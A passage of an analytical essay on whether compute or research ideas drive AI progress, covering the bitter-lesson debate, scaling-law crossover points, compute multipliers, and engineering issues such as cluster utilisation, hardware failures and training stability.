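About a week later, Patel (2025) replied in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* that imitation and reinforcement learning are continuous with each other and work well together. Predicting the next word resembles a very short episode of reinforcement learning, in which the model makes a guess and finds out whether it was right. A model also has no successes to learn from until it can solve some hard problems by itself, and imitation makes it good enough to do that. He compares human text to fossil fuel, which will run out but can still be a necessary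 step towards something better.

Andrew Trask, in *The Bitter Lesson's Bitter Lesson*, accepts that babies and animals don't learn by imitation, but says that learning everything from scratch would mean running evolution again, which would take an enormous amount of compute. Even someone who cares only about using compute well therefore has a reason to start from human text. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* calls Sutton's description of language models "deeply confused" and complains that his supporters insist a model can never do something even when shown a model doing it.

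Events since the interview have favoured Patel on whether language models are a good place to start. In June 2026, according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*, Sutton argued that generative AI can't make real discoveries because it can't evaluate its own outputs. By the end of that year, systems built on language models had proved theorems that had defeated mathematicians for decades, and a proof checker could confirm many of the results. They could also finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Even when a model needed help to evaluate its work, a system that paired it with a checker could make a discovery.

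Sutton told Patel in 2025 that mathematical problems differ from problems in the physical world because a system can calculate the consequences of each mathematical step, whereas it has to learn the consequences of physical actions. He repeated the point to Sequoia Capital in 2026, when he said that AI still couldn't learn a model of an unfamiliar world and then plan with it. The successes in mathematics don't refute that, but they do count against his claim that starting with human knowledge always turns out badly, unless he means only that something better will eventually come along.

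### Oak Lab

Sutton was more generous about language models in the 2026 podcast. He called them an amazing scientific breakthrough and guessed that fluent language was 20 or 25% of intelligence. He now considered them both a positive and a negative example of the bitter lesson.

Sutton called synthetic data "a big mistake". His co-founder Khurram Javed asked who would produce it if all the engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic went on holiday. When one of the hosts objected that some self-driving car companies had trained successfully in simulation, Javed told her to count the engineers who had built and corrected the simulator. Both men think agents should learn their own simulators, so that the agents can correct errors without waiting for a person to notice them.

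Oak Lab, based in Toronto, is their attempt to build such agents. Its ideas follow a design that Sutton had presented in a talk the year before, which Amii summarized in *The OaK Architecture* (2025). Every part of the system keeps learning, and each weight has its own step size, which sets how far the weight moves after an error. Current models can lose much of what they knew if they learn from one new example at a time. Sutton thinks separate step sizes would help prevent this, because most weights would hardly move. He would also keep adding new units with random weights so that the network doesn't run out of variety.

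The first research post from Richard Sutton's new lab presents an algorithm that learns which signals are predictive and gives credit only to those, according to The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack*. In the founders' tests, it found the real pattern in noisy data where the standard training method failed. According to BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*, the lab says its methods need orders of magnitude less compute and energy, partly because they don't store or replay data.

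Its long-term goal is an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses. Javed told Sequoia Capital that this is impossible with current memory technology, but he thinks it could be possible in five to ten years. Small tests on noisy data are a long way from a system that could compete with today's leading models.

### What a better method would do to the largest buyers

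If Sutton is right, the firms that spend the most on compute are scaling a method that will be replaced, and they would lose some of their investment. Javed thinks a lab would have to use Oak Lab's algorithms to train a new model from scratch, rather than to train an existing language model further, because the algorithms also learn how to learn. Specially written exercises and simulated offices would probably lose much of their value too.

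AI chips would keep more of their value in a move to Oak Lab's approach, because Oak Lab still plans to train neural networks and most AI chips can run many kinds of network. The move might waste some of the chips' computing power, since today's chips are most efficient when they process many examples at once, whereas Oak Lab wants agents to learn from one stream of experience. Brooks warned in 2019 that chips designed for one kind of network would lock their owners into it, and this is a bigger risk for a firm with very specialised hardware.

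If a small lab found a method with a compute multiplier of 100, it could match a rival with 100 times its compute. But once the rival adopted the method, it would again have 100 times the lab's effective compute, and it could use all of it if the method scaled. A new method would therefore give a small lab a lasting lead over the largest buyer of compute only if that buyer failed to adopt it.

Javed thinks the big labs would fail to switch to a new approach. He told Sequoia Capital that a new approach is almost certain to give worse results before it gives better ones, and that firms locked into a product can't accept that. As a founder who competes with these labs, he has an obvious reason to say so, but the problem is real. DeepMind made such a change when it went from AlphaGo to AlphaZero in less than two years, but no customers depended on AlphaGo. A firm with a billion users would have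 to put chips and good researchers into a method that still looked worse than the product it was selling.

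## What makes a method scale, and what finding one is worth

In the second half of Wei and Chung's 2024 *Stanford CS25* lecture, Hyung Won Chung, then a researcher at OpenAI, explained a more general form of Javed's warning that a new approach gives worse results before it gives better ones. He started from Sutton's figures, which he reads as showing that a dollar buys ten times as much compute every five years. He said that compute is getting cheaper faster than people are becoming better researchers, so researchers should use it rather than compete with it.

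### Structure that helps at first

Chung uses "structure" to mean any assumption people build into a model that limits what it can learn. He sketches a graph of performance against compute. A method with a lot of structure does better when compute is scarce, then levels off. One with less structure hardly works at first, but it keeps improving and eventually passes the other. A third method with even less structure would pass both, but only with far more compute.

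So Chung thinks researchers who have enough compute for the second method but not for the third should use the second, even though it has more structure. They should remember that they are adding structure only because they are short of compute, and remove it when they have more. Chung thinks the field is good at adding structure and bad at removing it, because a clever addition earns its inventor a publication. He concludes that whatever is better in the long term "almost necessarily looks worse now".

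Sutton describes two approaches, one of which wins. In Chung's account, the right approach changes as compute grows, so Deep Blue's builders could have been right to use 8,000 features in 1997, and AlphaZero's builders could have been right to use none 20 years later.

One of Chung's examples is BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT reads a passage in both directions at once and produces a label, such as whether a review is positive. It can't write text, and leaving that out made the problem much easier. Chung recalls that reading in both directions raised scores on one question-answering test by perhaps 20 points. In his experience it made little difference at larger scales, and it is a nuisance in a chatbot because the model has to process the whole conversation again at every turn. His longest example is the original Transformer, which has separate weights for its input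 and its output. That suited translation, where the two are in different languages. He thinks it makes little sense in a chatbot, where each answer becomes part of the next input. The GPT models use the same weights for both and read only from left to right, a design that Chung thinks has less structure.

A student in the audience wasn't sure, because sharing the weights could also count as more structure. Chung replied that the matter was "somewhat subjective". This is a weakness in his advice to prefer less structure. If experts can disagree about which of two designs has less, researchers can't use the advice to choose between them and have to measure how each one improves with compute.

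### Where two methods cross

The scaling law E = kC⁻ᵃ gives the point at which one method overtakes another. This time C is the compute a firm actually uses, and each method has its own k and a. A larger k means more error at the smallest scale, and a larger a means the error falls faster as compute grows. If method 2 has the larger k and the larger a, it starts behind and draws level where the two errors are equal:

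k₁C^(−a₁) = k₂C^(−a₂), which gives C = (k₂/k₁)^(1/(a₂ − a₁))

Suppose, for illustration, that method A has an error of C^(−0.05) and method B has an error of 1.2 × C^(−0.07), where C is compute in arbitrary units.

| Compute | Error with A | Error with B | Compute A needs to match B, relative to B's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.20 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.16 |
| 10,000 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 1.04 |
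| 1,000,000 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 6.6 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 41 |

B is 20% worse than A at the smallest scale but overtakes it near C = 9,100. At a million units of compute, A would need about 6.6 times as much to match B.

A team that compares the two methods once, in a small experiment, will choose A. A team that also tries them at 100 units will see B's disadvantage shrink from 20% to about 9%, and may suspect that B will eventually overtake A. Jason Wei, Chung's co-lecturer, gave researchers one piece of advice, which was to plot how a result changes with scale, because a single result doesn't show whether doing more of the same is worthwhile.

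Even then, the team has to guess. If B's exponent were really 0.065, the crossing point would move from about 9,100 to about 190,000, and a small experiment could easily miss that difference in the exponent. The team also has to guess whether the trend will continue at sizes it hasn't tried. Knowing the bitter lesson doesn't help much with either guess, since A and B may both be general methods that learn from data.

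### When small experiments mislead

*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) reports a crossing of this kind in real models. Developers normally filter the web pages they train models on, and a standard filter can discard 98% of the text. The researchers took a sample of 670 million tokens (words or pieces of words) from a public web archive, made five filtered versions, and trained models of different sizes on the original sample and each filtered version. As compute grew, the unfiltered text went from the worst choice to the best. Large models even benefited from extra documents with their words in random order.

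Today's developers may still be right to filter. Mohri and colleagues estimate that using the whole archive of 240 trillion tokens would become the best choice at around 10³⁰ FLOP, about 10,000 times the compute of the largest runs so far. Their experiments also held the supply of text fixed, so training on filtered text meant repeating the same pages many more times. A filter is therefore a good example of the kind of structure Chung describes, which is useful now but worth removing later.

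Advantages can also shrink with scale. An optimizer is the rule that adjusts a model's weights after each batch of examples, and inventors of new optimizers often say theirs train a model 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the standard one. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Ma, 2025) compared ten optimizers and found that the best were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW for models with 100 million weights, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. A firm that tested them only on small models would expect a much larger speedup than it would get on a large one.

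In reinforcement learning, methods can differ in the best result they will ever reach. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by a single chip) training language models, mostly on mathematics problems. They describe a model's progress with an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (M − R₀) / (1 + (H/C)ˢ)

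R is the share of new problems the model solves after training with compute C, and R₀ is the share it solved at the start. M is the ceiling that R approaches, H is the compute at which R has made half its gain, and s sets how steeply R rises. Most of the popular tricks the researchers tested changed how fast the model improved but barely moved the ceiling. But computing the model's last layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Some methods that looked better at low compute had lower ceilings, which they present as a case of the bitter lesson.

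They also argue that a team can spot the better methods early. In their largest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the next 50,000. This is encouraging, but it tests the prediction over only a doubling of compute. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that performance usually levels off far beyond the compute most researchers have access to. Formulas with and without a ceiling both fitted the existing data almost perfectly. Predictions held up well to about twice the compute in mathematics but were less reliable in coding and planning. A small lab may therefore be unable to tell that its favourite method is about to stop improving.

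### What a better method is worth

A method's compute multiplier can change with the size of the run. B's multiplier over A is 0.03 in the smallest run and 6.6 at a million units, so B adds to a firm's effective compute (the compute it uses times the multiplier) only in runs large enough for the multiplier to exceed 1.

A firm with 1/*n* of a rival's compute can lead only if its multiplier is more than *n* times the rival's. In the example, a firm that discovers B and uses a million units of compute has the effective compute of a firm using 6.6 million on A. It beats a rival that uses 5 million on A and loses to one that uses 10 million. Once both rivals adopt B, the firm loses to both.

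Once the richer rival also adopts B, the discoverer is further behind than it was at the start. When both used A, the rival with ten times the compute had 11% less error. When both use B, it has 15% less, because extra compute reduces error more with B. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that a tenfold gap in compute stays tenfold if both sides benefit equally from the same trick. That is true of a method with a constant multiplier, but with a method like B, the gap in effective compute, measured by how much compute A would need to match the same results, grows from tenfold to about 25-fold.

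Most discoveries are much smaller. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* quotes Dario Amodei as saying that every frontier company regularly finds compute multipliers, often about 1.2, sometimes about 2 and occasionally about 10. The higher estimate of Anthropic's disadvantage against OpenAI in 2025 is 2.4 times less compute. If multipliers combined perfectly and a rival found none of them, a firm would need five multipliers of 1.2 to make up for that gap, and 13 to make up for having ten times less compute.

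A lead in time can be worth more than that suggests. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that better methods and data together cut the compute needed for a given result about tenfold each year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. At that rate, a firm whose methods are six months ahead of a rival's would need about 3.2 times less compute for the same result, with a range of 1.4 to 7. Musk treated a six-month gap in ideas as small enough for hardware to decide the race, but by this estimate it could outweigh OpenAI's entire compute advantage over Anthropic. The estimate is very rough, though, and part of the measured improvement may come from using old methods with more compute, in which case a six-month lead in methods is worth less.

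One kind of multiplier helps a firm catch up but doesn't put it in the lead. A small firm can train its model on the outputs of a stronger one, which engineers call distillation. This can save a great deal of compute, but Epoch AI points out that it doesn't give access to capabilities beyond those of the stronger model.

The value to a customer of a lead in effective compute depends on the customer's work. In the example, the discoverer of B beats the first rival by only about 1% in error. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares developers whose spending grows exponentially with developers whose spending stays fixed, where both groups benefit from better chips and methods. The gap between them eventually disappears on any score with a maximum, such as the percentage of tasks a model completes correctly, but it can last or keep growing on a measure with no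 maximum, such as the length of task a model can finish. A programmer who only wants short tasks done reliably will eventually hardly notice which model is ahead, while one who wants to hand over longer and longer projects will still notice.

### Progress that depends on scale

Researchers usually describe progress in methods as a single rate, as if everyone benefited equally. One well-known estimate is that better methods cut the compute needed to train a language model 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace the sources of this gain by removing improvements from a small model, one or several at a time, and measuring how much more compute it then needed. Most individual improvements saved less than half the compute. Together, they cut compute 7.9-fold compared with an older kind of network,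 while multiplying the separate gains had predicted a 21.7-fold cut. Someone who adds up the gains from a firm's small discoveries will therefore probably overestimate their combined value.

Adding other researchers' estimates for changes they hadn't tested brought the total gain to less than 100-fold at small scale. To explain the rest, they compared the Transformer with the LSTM, a network commonly used for language before 2017. An LSTM reads one word at a time and carries a memory forward. The Transformer's error fell faster as compute grew, with an exponent of 0.093 against the LSTM's 0.067. Extrapolating to the training budgets of 2023, they estimate that the move to the Transformer gave a 352-fold gain.

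A second change that mattered more at scale was a better way to divide compute between model size and the amount of training text. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI recommended putting most extra compute into larger models. Two years later, researchers at DeepMind found that the amount of text should grow as fast as the model. The two approaches give similar results at the sizes OpenAI had tested, but their results differ at larger sizes. Even a leading laboratory with excellent researchers had chosen a method that scaled badly, and later work traced the mistake partly to the small scale of its tests.

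Gundlach and colleagues can account for a total multiplier of about 3,360 at 2023 budgets. These two changes contribute 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. A developer training with only 10¹⁶ FLOP would have gained a factor of about 20 from all the new methods, less than the factor of about 32 from a decade of Moore's law. So the same published discoveries helped the largest developers far more than the small ones.

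The exact figures are very uncertain. The experiments took three days on eight chips, with models of at most 29 million weights, and Epoch AI criticizes the results for relying on extrapolation across five orders of magnitude. If the error at 10¹⁶ FLOP stays fixed, changing the difference between the two exponents by a quarter in either direction moves the total from 3,360 to as little as 485 or as much as 35,860. But the savings do seem to grow with compute, and the researchers may have underestimated this effect. They treat mixture-of-experts, a design in which each word uses only part of the model, as saving a constant factor of two. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two other studies that found savings of 7 and 20 times, which grew with compute.

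Forethought, a research organisation, also concludes that if a method's advantage grows with scale, a firm with more compute needs less skill to notice it. If nobody had invented the Transformer until 2026, even a clumsy version would obviously beat an LSTM on today's hardware. It might be 100 times as efficient as the LSTM, where a good version would be 1,000 times as efficient. In the example with A and B, a firm with 1,000 units needs excellent judgement to see that B is promising, whereas a firm with a hundred million only has to try it. Somebody in the richer firm must still have the idea and get permission to test it.

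Compute multipliers also miss part of what a new method does. For *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with each combination of seven model recipes and seven public collections of text from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, newer recipes gave a multiplier of 3.7 and newer data gave one of 12. Patel and Han think the main contribution of research on models was to let developers use far more compute without training breaking down, as it can when the numbers inside the network grow out of control. They therefore don't conclude that this research mattered less. A method that makes a run ten times larger possible may save no compute on a run of the old size.

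### Who found the Transformer and reasoning models

Eight researchers working at Google introduced the Transformer in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). They trained their larger model for three and a half days on one machine with eight Nvidia P100 chips. By their own estimate this took about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than a millionth of what the largest runs use today. Google had a lot of compute even then, and the researchers must have had many failed attempts, but a good university laboratory could have paid for the final run.

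At 2017 compute levels, Gundlach and colleagues estimate the Transformer's multiplier over the LSTM at about 77. They cite two earlier estimates, one of 60 and one of 20 to 50. Any of these multipliers would let a firm beat a rival that had ten times its compute but still used LSTMs. Google published the design in 2017, however, and OpenAI built GPT-1 on it the next year.

The Transformer fits poorly with Chung's rule that better methods look worse at first. Putting the fitted values of Gundlach and colleagues into the crossing formula gives a crossing point of about 10¹³ FLOP, which a modern chip can perform in about a hundredth of a second. That is well below the range of their fit, so the number is only a rough guide, but the Transformer was already ahead in the smallest runs they used. Researchers in 2017 didn't have to accept worse results at first to get better ones later. The hard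 part was predicting how much the Transformer's lead would grow and deciding what to train it to do.

OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was the first reasoning model, meaning one trained by reinforcement learning to think at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-4o, would have needed about nine times as much pre-training compute to match o1 on a test of difficult science questions. Estimates for other tests and for Anthropic's models ranged from 1 to 100 times, centred on about 10. The extra training probably added less than 20% to the cost of the original training run.

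Part of this gain comes from using more compute on each answer. Epoch AI attributes roughly half of the gain in Anthropic's models to training and half to longer thinking, which made answers 10 to 20 times as long. A firm serving millions of users has to pay for the extra compute. About a tenth of the benchmarks showed almost no gain. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* describes reasoning as an improvement as big as the Transformer on some benchmarks, but that depends on the scale of the comparison, since estimates for the Transformer range from 20 to several hundred.

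OpenAI had a research compute budget of billions of dollars, so it could spend far more on its discovery than the Transformer's inventors did. But the new stage of training took little compute at first. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an early reasoning model from China, used 100,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning, according to Khatri and colleagues. That is about four days on 1,000 chips, and less than 4% of the compute used for its pre-training. OpenAI increased the compute for this stage more than tenfold between o1 and o3.

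The method needed a language model as its starting point, and that model was the expensive part. Reinforcement learning needs some successes to reward, so Forethought thinks it works very badly, or not at all, below a certain scale. Epoch AI similarly suspects that reasoning training would have been useless on a model as small as GPT-2. A clever researcher with little compute could have had the idea in 2019, tested it properly on a small model, and correctly concluded that it didn't work at that scale.

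This is good evidence that compute helps firms find methods as well as use them. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Google, which both have a lot of compute, developed modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. But OpenAI released the first reasoning model, even though Google, Meta and Anthropic also had language models strong enough to train into one.

Firms with little compute also find methods that scale. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Yet MiniMax had already found a precision problem and published a fix when Khatri and colleagues corrected the problem in their experiments, which raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. They also chose MiniMax's training objective over the alternatives they tested. They did this work at Meta, which has far more chips than MiniMax on which to use the fix and the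 objective.

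## Turning purchased chips into a trained model

Meta's extra chips help it only if its engineers can keep them doing useful arithmetic. Sutton recommends methods that "leverage" computation, and for a firm that has just taken delivery of 100,000 chips, that is largely an engineering problem. The compute that ends up in the model is

useful FLOP = chips × peak FLOP per second × utilisation × seconds

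A chip's peak is the fastest it can calculate in theory. Utilisation is the share of that peak used to train the model. The rest is lost while chips wait for data or for each other, or stand idle after a breakdown.

Suppose a firm runs 100,000 chips for 90 days, and each can perform 10¹⁵ FLOP a second. At 40% utilisation it gets about 3.1 × 10²⁶ useful FLOP. At 20% it gets half that, the same as a rival with 50,000 chips at 40%. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) assumes a rental price of $2 an hour for a chip of roughly this speed. At that price the firm's 90 days would cost $432 million, and if its utilisation were 20%, it would be spending $216 million more than the same computation would cost at 40%.

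### Splitting the model and moving the data

A large model doesn't fit on one chip. Meta's Llama 3 405B has 405 billion weights, which take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, and the H100 chips that trained it had 80 gigabytes of memory. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes four ways of dividing the work, which Meta combined:

- tensor parallelism splits a single table of weights among several chips
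- pipeline parallelism gives each group of chips different layers of the model, and the groups pass their results along like an assembly line
- context parallelism splits a long passage of text
- data parallelism gives each group of chips different examples, then combines the changes they propose to the weights

Each method requires chips to exchange data. Chips that share a table of weights exchange results constantly, so Meta kept them inside one server of eight chips, where the links are fastest. Groups working on different examples exchange data that is much less urgent, so they could sit further apart. Meta's utilisation fell from 43% with 8,192 chips to 41% with 16,384 because each group had less text to process at every step. Doubling the chips therefore gave about 1.9 times the compute.

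DeepSeek had to work with slower links. Its H800 chips resemble the H100, but Nvidia had cut the speed of the links within a server from 900 to 400 gigabytes a second to comply with regulations. DeepSeek's network could in theory have connected 16,384 chips, but regulation limited it to just over 2,000. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) explains how the engineers designed the model around this hardware. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 256 experts (small sub-networks) to choose from in a layer. Each token goes to eight of them, which could be anywhere in the cluster, so the engineers arranged the experts in eight groups, each on its own server, and allowed a token to visit at most four servers. They avoided tensor parallelism during training. They also scheduled the work so that the chips could do some calculations while data for others was travelling.

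DeepSeek's utilisation was 39% or 44%, depending on how one counts part of the calculation. This was impressive engineering, but it only roughly matched what Meta achieved with better links. (DeepSeek measured utilisation against the chip's peak for 16-bit arithmetic. It did much of the work with 8-bit numbers, for which the peak is higher, so the chips were further below their actual limit.) Yet DeepSeek's main training run took only about 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of Llama 3's 3.8 × 10²⁵, and DeepSeek reported better results than any other open model. Most of that saving came from a compute multiplier that Meta could also have used, a model design that uses only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion weights for each token.

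By 2026 DeepSeek was overlapping more of its data transfers with calculation. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes software that processes the model's experts in waves, so that chips calculate on one wave while the data for the next arrives. On general workloads, the software served models 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as good alternatives, and DeepSeek tested it on both Nvidia's and Huawei's chips. DeepSeek calculates that a link needs only about one gigabyte a second of bandwidth for every 6.1 trillion FLOP a second of computing speed, and advises chip makers not to keep adding bandwidth beyond that. A firm with engineers this good can get by with cheaper or more restricted hardware.

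Published utilisation figures don't vary enormously. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites the highest here, 55.2%, for a ByteDance system with 12,288 chips. That is about 1.4 times Meta's figure, but the two firms trained different models, so skill may not explain all of the difference.

### Surviving broken chips

These percentages describe how fast a job goes while it is running, but utilisation over a whole run also depends on how much time the job spends stopped. In ordinary training all the chips work in step, so one broken chip can stop thousands of others. During 54 days of training Llama 3, Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours. Software restarted the job from saved copies of the model, and staff had to do significant manual work only three times. Training still ran more than 90% of the time.

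A larger cluster breaks down more often and takes longer to restart. In *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) report that a job at Meta with about 32,000 chips spent 95–97% of its time training. They estimate that at 100,000 chips something fails every 18 minutes. Restarting takes about 10 minutes, which leaves 8 minutes in every 18 for training, or 44%. Tripling the number of chips would therefore give Meta only about 1.4 times as much training. If doubling again to 200,000 chips also doubled the failure rate, something would fail every nine minutes, before the restart had finished, and the job would make no progress.

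To avoid restarting the whole cluster, Salpekar and colleagues divide it into groups of thousands of chips, each with its own copy of the model. When a chip fails, only its group stops. The others keep training, and the repaired group copies their current weights before it rejoins. This cuts the delay from 10 minutes to 3 and raises the share of time spent training from 44% to 80%. Without it, Meta would have needed about 80,000 more chips to do the same amount of training, even if the extra chips never failed. The researchers measured the delays on 98,000 chips, but they tested the effect on the model's quality on only 256 and extrapolated.

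ByteDance kept a job on 9,600 chips training for 97% of the time over three months, according to Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*. Its system keeps spare machines ready and removes a whole group of suspect machines without waiting to find the faulty one. It can also undo recent code changes, because engineers cause some failures by changing the code during a run. They make these changes because techniques that worked well in small tests are often not the best at full size. One job on 1,000 chips went through 28 runs in ten days, and its utilisation rose as engineers improved it between restarts.

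Faults that give no error message are the hardest to find. A damaged chip can keep working and produce wrong numbers, which then spread to the rest of the model. Google estimated that this happened every week or two while it trained Gemini, according to *LLM-PRISM* (2026). On its 32,000-chip job, Meta traced 37 interruptions from such numerical errors to seven servers, and each investigation took between several hours and several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring weights out of two trillion had suddenly jumped by more than ten million.

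### Keeping training stable

Training can also go wrong on chips that work perfectly. When numbers inside the network grow too large, the model's error can shoot up, which engineers call a loss spike. DeepSeek-V3 had no unrecoverable loss spikes during training, and its engineers never had to go back to an earlier copy of the model.

DeepSeek's engineers had more trouble with DeepSeek-V4, whose larger version has 1.6 trillion weights. When they went back to an earlier copy of the model, the spikes eventually returned. They noticed that spikes always came with extreme values in the expert layers, and that the way the model assigned tokens to experts seemed to make them worse. One remedy was to assign tokens using a slightly older version of the weights. This made training about 20% slower, so they switched it on only after a spike. The other remedy was to cap certain values at 10. DeepSeek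 says it doesn't yet have a full theoretical explanation of why these work.

DeepSeek had chosen an optimizer called Muon for this model partly because it found training more stable with Muon. *Musec* (Liu, Wang and Luo, 2026) describes Muon as prone to loss spikes and uncontrolled growth of the weights, and proposes a modified version. Since specialists still disagree about a tool this basic, a firm that buys chips also needs people who can work out what is happening in its own training run.

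### Settings that nobody can test at full size

A firm can't train its largest model ten times to see which settings work best. *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives this as the main reason for OpenAI's work on predictable scaling. OpenAI trained small models in the same way as GPT-4, each with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute, and fitted a scaling law to their errors. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI used this law to predict the model's final error very accurately. It also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve programming problems, which worked well at most levels of difficulty, though GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems included.

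Meta did something similar for Llama 3. It used training runs of at most 10²² FLOP to calculate that a budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP should go into a model with 402 billion weights, and it built one with 405 billion. Meta also found that at large budgets, making the model slightly too big or too small hardly changes the result.

Training is more sensitive to the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step. As the rate falls below its best value, the trained model gets gradually worse, but if the rate is too high, training becomes unstable and the error rises sharply, according to *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026). The best rate usually changes with the size of the model, so researchers find it on a small model and use a rule to adjust it for the large one. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere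 Optimization* (2026) reports that a better rule made the same optimizer 1.58 times as efficient with compute. With the poorer rule, the optimizer had looked competitive at medium model sizes but fell behind at larger ones. Why such rules work is poorly understood, according to *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (2025).

A prediction from small models therefore depends on everything else going right. OpenAI could predict GPT-4's error because it had first built methods that behaved the same way at every size, which was the difficult part. DeepSeek similarly tested 8-bit arithmetic on models with 16 billion and 230 billion weights, found that it reduced accuracy by less than 0.25%, and only then used it in the full run. The widely quoted cost of that run, $5.576 million, excludes all such experiments.

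### How much the engineers can add

A defender of the compute reading can reply that firms have little to gain from higher utilisation. Utilisation can't exceed 100%, so a firm at 40% can improve by at most a factor of 2.5, and matching ByteDance's 55% would give it a factor of 1.4. That would cancel the lowest estimate of OpenAI's compute advantage over Anthropic in 2025, but not a tenfold advantage. Engineers can also raise a chip's peak speed by using 8-bit numbers, as DeepSeek did, but they can't keep halving the precision for long.

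The possible loss is much bigger than the possible gain. A crash usually sets training back by minutes, because the firm has a recent copy of the model. A badly chosen learning rate or a subtle bug may waste the whole $432 million in the example if nobody notices until the finished model turns out to be poor. It is hard to say how often this happens, because Meta, DeepSeek and OpenAI reported on models they finished and released, and a firm has little reason to publish an account of a run it abandoned.

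This partly supports the researcher reading, because the largest buyer depends most on good engineers. A firm with 2,000 chips can restart everything after each failure and lose little, but a firm with 100,000 that does the same loses more than half its training time. However, a firm can only learn to run 100,000 chips by having them. Even Meta couldn't repeat its restart tests at that size enough times to average out the noise. Engineers can also take the skill with them when they leave. The paper on Meta's 100,000-chip method lists one author at Thinking Machines, a competing AI company, and another at Genesis Molecular AI.

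### Coding agents as engineers

AI may soon make this skill much less scarce. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (October 2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert predicts that models will be "superhuman distributed GPU engineers in a few years" because the work is easy to check. An agent can change the code, measure how many tokens each chip processes per second, and keep the change if the number goes up. Lambert notes that the best researchers today are known for making their ideas work on complicated infrastructure. As engineering stops being the bottleneck, he expects good ideas to become more valuable than good execution.

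His argument is convincing for speed, which an agent can measure in minutes, but weaker for stability. A loss spike may appear only after weeks of training on a very large model, and an agent can't try 50 remedies on a run that its owner can afford only once. Agents could still help a lot with the diagnosis, but like people, they could run few full-size tests.

John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, is more cautious about the overall effect. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he says a model may write far more code than a person without making that person 100 times as productive, because work stalls wherever the model has poor judgement or can't check itself. Lambert himself wrote in December, in *RSI's human factors* (2026), that models are still tools that need "expert craftsmen" to direct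 and correct them.

If Lambert is right about the next few years, the firms with the worst utilisation will benefit most. An agent that raised every firm's utilisation to 60% would triple the useful compute of a firm at 20%, but add only a fifth to that of a firm at 50%. The advantage that a few experienced teams now have would mostly disappear, and the differences between firms would depend more on how many chips they have and what they decide to train on them.

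## Research judgement, experiments and AI systems that do research

If agents take over the engineering, as Lambert expects, firms will compete more on ideas. But an idea about training is of little use until somebody tests it, and testing takes chips. The chips a firm uses for this are its experimental compute. It also needs research judgement, often called research taste, which is skill in choosing which ideas to test and in interpreting the results. The firm with the most chips will lead easily if chips can make up for poor judgement, but otherwise it may not lead at all.

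### What experiments cost

Epoch AI wrote in April 2026 that experiments take most of the compute spending at AI developers, because researchers often have to check that a method still works as models get bigger. This agrees with Denain and Wu's estimates for OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax. Epoch AI thinks the cost of experiments is one reason so many notable discoveries came from firms with a lot of compute.

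Another reason is pay. Junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, while their counterparts at DeepSeek earn between $100,000 and $200,000. The American salaries are still about twice as high after adjusting for the cost of living. A shortage of compute does have one advantage, because it pushes a small developer to try risky methods that might save a lot. A large developer tends to stick to proven methods because a failed gamble on a huge training run costs much more.

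In a footnote, Epoch AI mentions the objection that perhaps the famous discoveries didn't need much compute and rich firms just happened to make them. It replies that the discoverers' wealth is still significant. This reply is weak because rich firms also employ more researchers and would probably discover more even if experiments were free.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) tests the objection more directly. Barnett took 36 pre-training improvements used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3, found the paper that introduced each one, and added up the compute for every experiment the paper described in enough detail. Researchers could have made about half of these improvements with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, or with hardware no faster than eight H100 chips.

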